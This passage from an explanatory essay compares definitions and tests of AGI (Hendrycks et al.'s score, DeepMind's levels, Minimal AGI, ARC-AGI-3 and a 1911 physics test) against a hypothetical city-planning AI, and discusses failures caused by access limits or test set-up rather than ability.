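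These are the latest scores that Hendrycks and colleagues list on the project's website, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The city planner would score below 100%, because one of the tasks is following a film. A system that scored 100% might still be unable to plan a district. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level AI, not specialised professional know-how or the combined skills of all educated people.

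"A Definition of AGI" gives ten cognitive abilities equal weight, which it acknowledges is a choice, and the total score can hide a serious gap. A system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia. The paper also warns about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness, such as searching a database to make up for poor recall.

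This last point is debatable, since human planning offices also depend on their files. A definition that discounts such aids may reject systems that are general but aren't built like a single human mind. But looking up a record is different from learning. A planner that consults ten years of files without improving its judgement lacks something an experienced colleague has, and this might harm the city.

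#### DeepMind's levels and Minimal AGI

Morris and colleagues rate systems on two scales, performance and generality. The performance levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at least as good as 90% of them
- Exceptional: at least as good as 99%
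- Superhuman: better than everyone

At each level, a system can be narrow or general. A general system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The chess computer Deep Blue was Exceptional but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only Emerging. The city-planning system would be narrow and at a high level. Its exact level is unclear because the scale compares a system with skilled individuals, and nobody plans districts alone, so testers would have to rank it among teams.

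Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the paper's authors, helped popularise the term AGI in the 2000s. He used it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which Morris and colleagues place at about the Competent level. His "Minimal AGI" sets a similar standard, based on what people typically manage rather than what the most gifted achieve. The city planner would fail this standard because it cannot learn a card game, which people typically can. A system that could do everything except plan cities might pass.

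#### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Tsinghua program beat professional planners but did badly by this definition, because it needed far more practice than they did.

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal of each game. The score for each level is

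(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 20, the system scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

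This is rapid progress at learning new games, but it hasn't made the models reliable at professional work. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The city planner has professional skill but can't pick up a simple game, so it would pass the planning test and fail the games test, the reverse of these models.

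#### Physics as known in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. This is a form of hindcasting that avoids the usual leak of later information, provided that nothing written after 1911 gets into the training data. It is also easier to grade than a hindcast of a city, because physicists know the right answer.

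The city planner would almost certainly fail the test, but so would nearly every human. By the LessWrong post's reasoning, this makes it a test of genius. A system that passed would have shown extraordinary originality in one field, but it might still not know how to plan the stages of a town's demolition.

| Standard | Whom the system must match | A system that plans cities but fails elsewhere | A system that does ordinary tasks but can't plan cities |
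|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | A well-educated adult | Not an AGI | Could be an AGI |
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults, on most cognitive tasks | Narrow, at a high level | Could be a Competent AGI |
| Minimal AGI | A typical person | Not an AGI | Could be an AGI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A good first-time player | Fails if it can't learn the games | Could pass |
| 1911 test | Einstein | Almost certainly fails | Probably fails |

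Under all of these standards, planning a city is neither sufficient nor necessary for general intelligence. The city-scale test measures whether a system can do the joint work of many professions on one large project, which the standards mostly leave out.

### When the planner is not at fault

A system can also fail for reasons unrelated to its intelligence, most clearly when it lacks legal authority. If an engineer refuses to sign any drawing made by software, a field trial will stop however good the drawing is. Morris and colleagues, like Nilsson, would judge a system by its potential rather than its deployment, because legal and social obstacles don't reflect what it can do. The 85-project comparison avoids most of this problem by having judges grade the plans instead of asking a council to adopt them.

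Missing data is harder to classify, because finding out what is under the ground is part of a planner's job. Suppose a plan puts a school on top of an old oil tank. There are several possible explanations:

- The planner could have ordered a trial pit and didn't. This is a failure of ability.
- The landowner refused to let anyone dig. The human team faced the same refusal, so the missing information doesn't explain why the AI system lost. The team may have hedged better, for example by leaving room to move the building.
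- The record of the tank is on paper in an archive that admits people but not software. The human team had an advantage that says nothing about the AI system's ability to plan.

These causes can change the result. Suppose the system wins 35 projects, five short of the 40 it needs to match the teams. A review finds that in 20 of its 50 losses, the human team used records the system could not access. The testers scan those records, rerun the system from the start on those 20 districts, and ask new judges to compare the plans. If it now wins 10 of the 20, its total rises to 45 and it passes.

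The testers' set-up can also cause a failure. Alberto observes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that in July 2026 a model that could work on open problems in mathematics scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games most people find manageable. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests.

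The city-scale test deliberately creates a similar interruption by starting a new session in week 9. If the system's plan fails at that point, the testers should repeat the project without the interruption. A system that then succeeds can plan a district but can't yet write notes good enough for a new session to continue the work.
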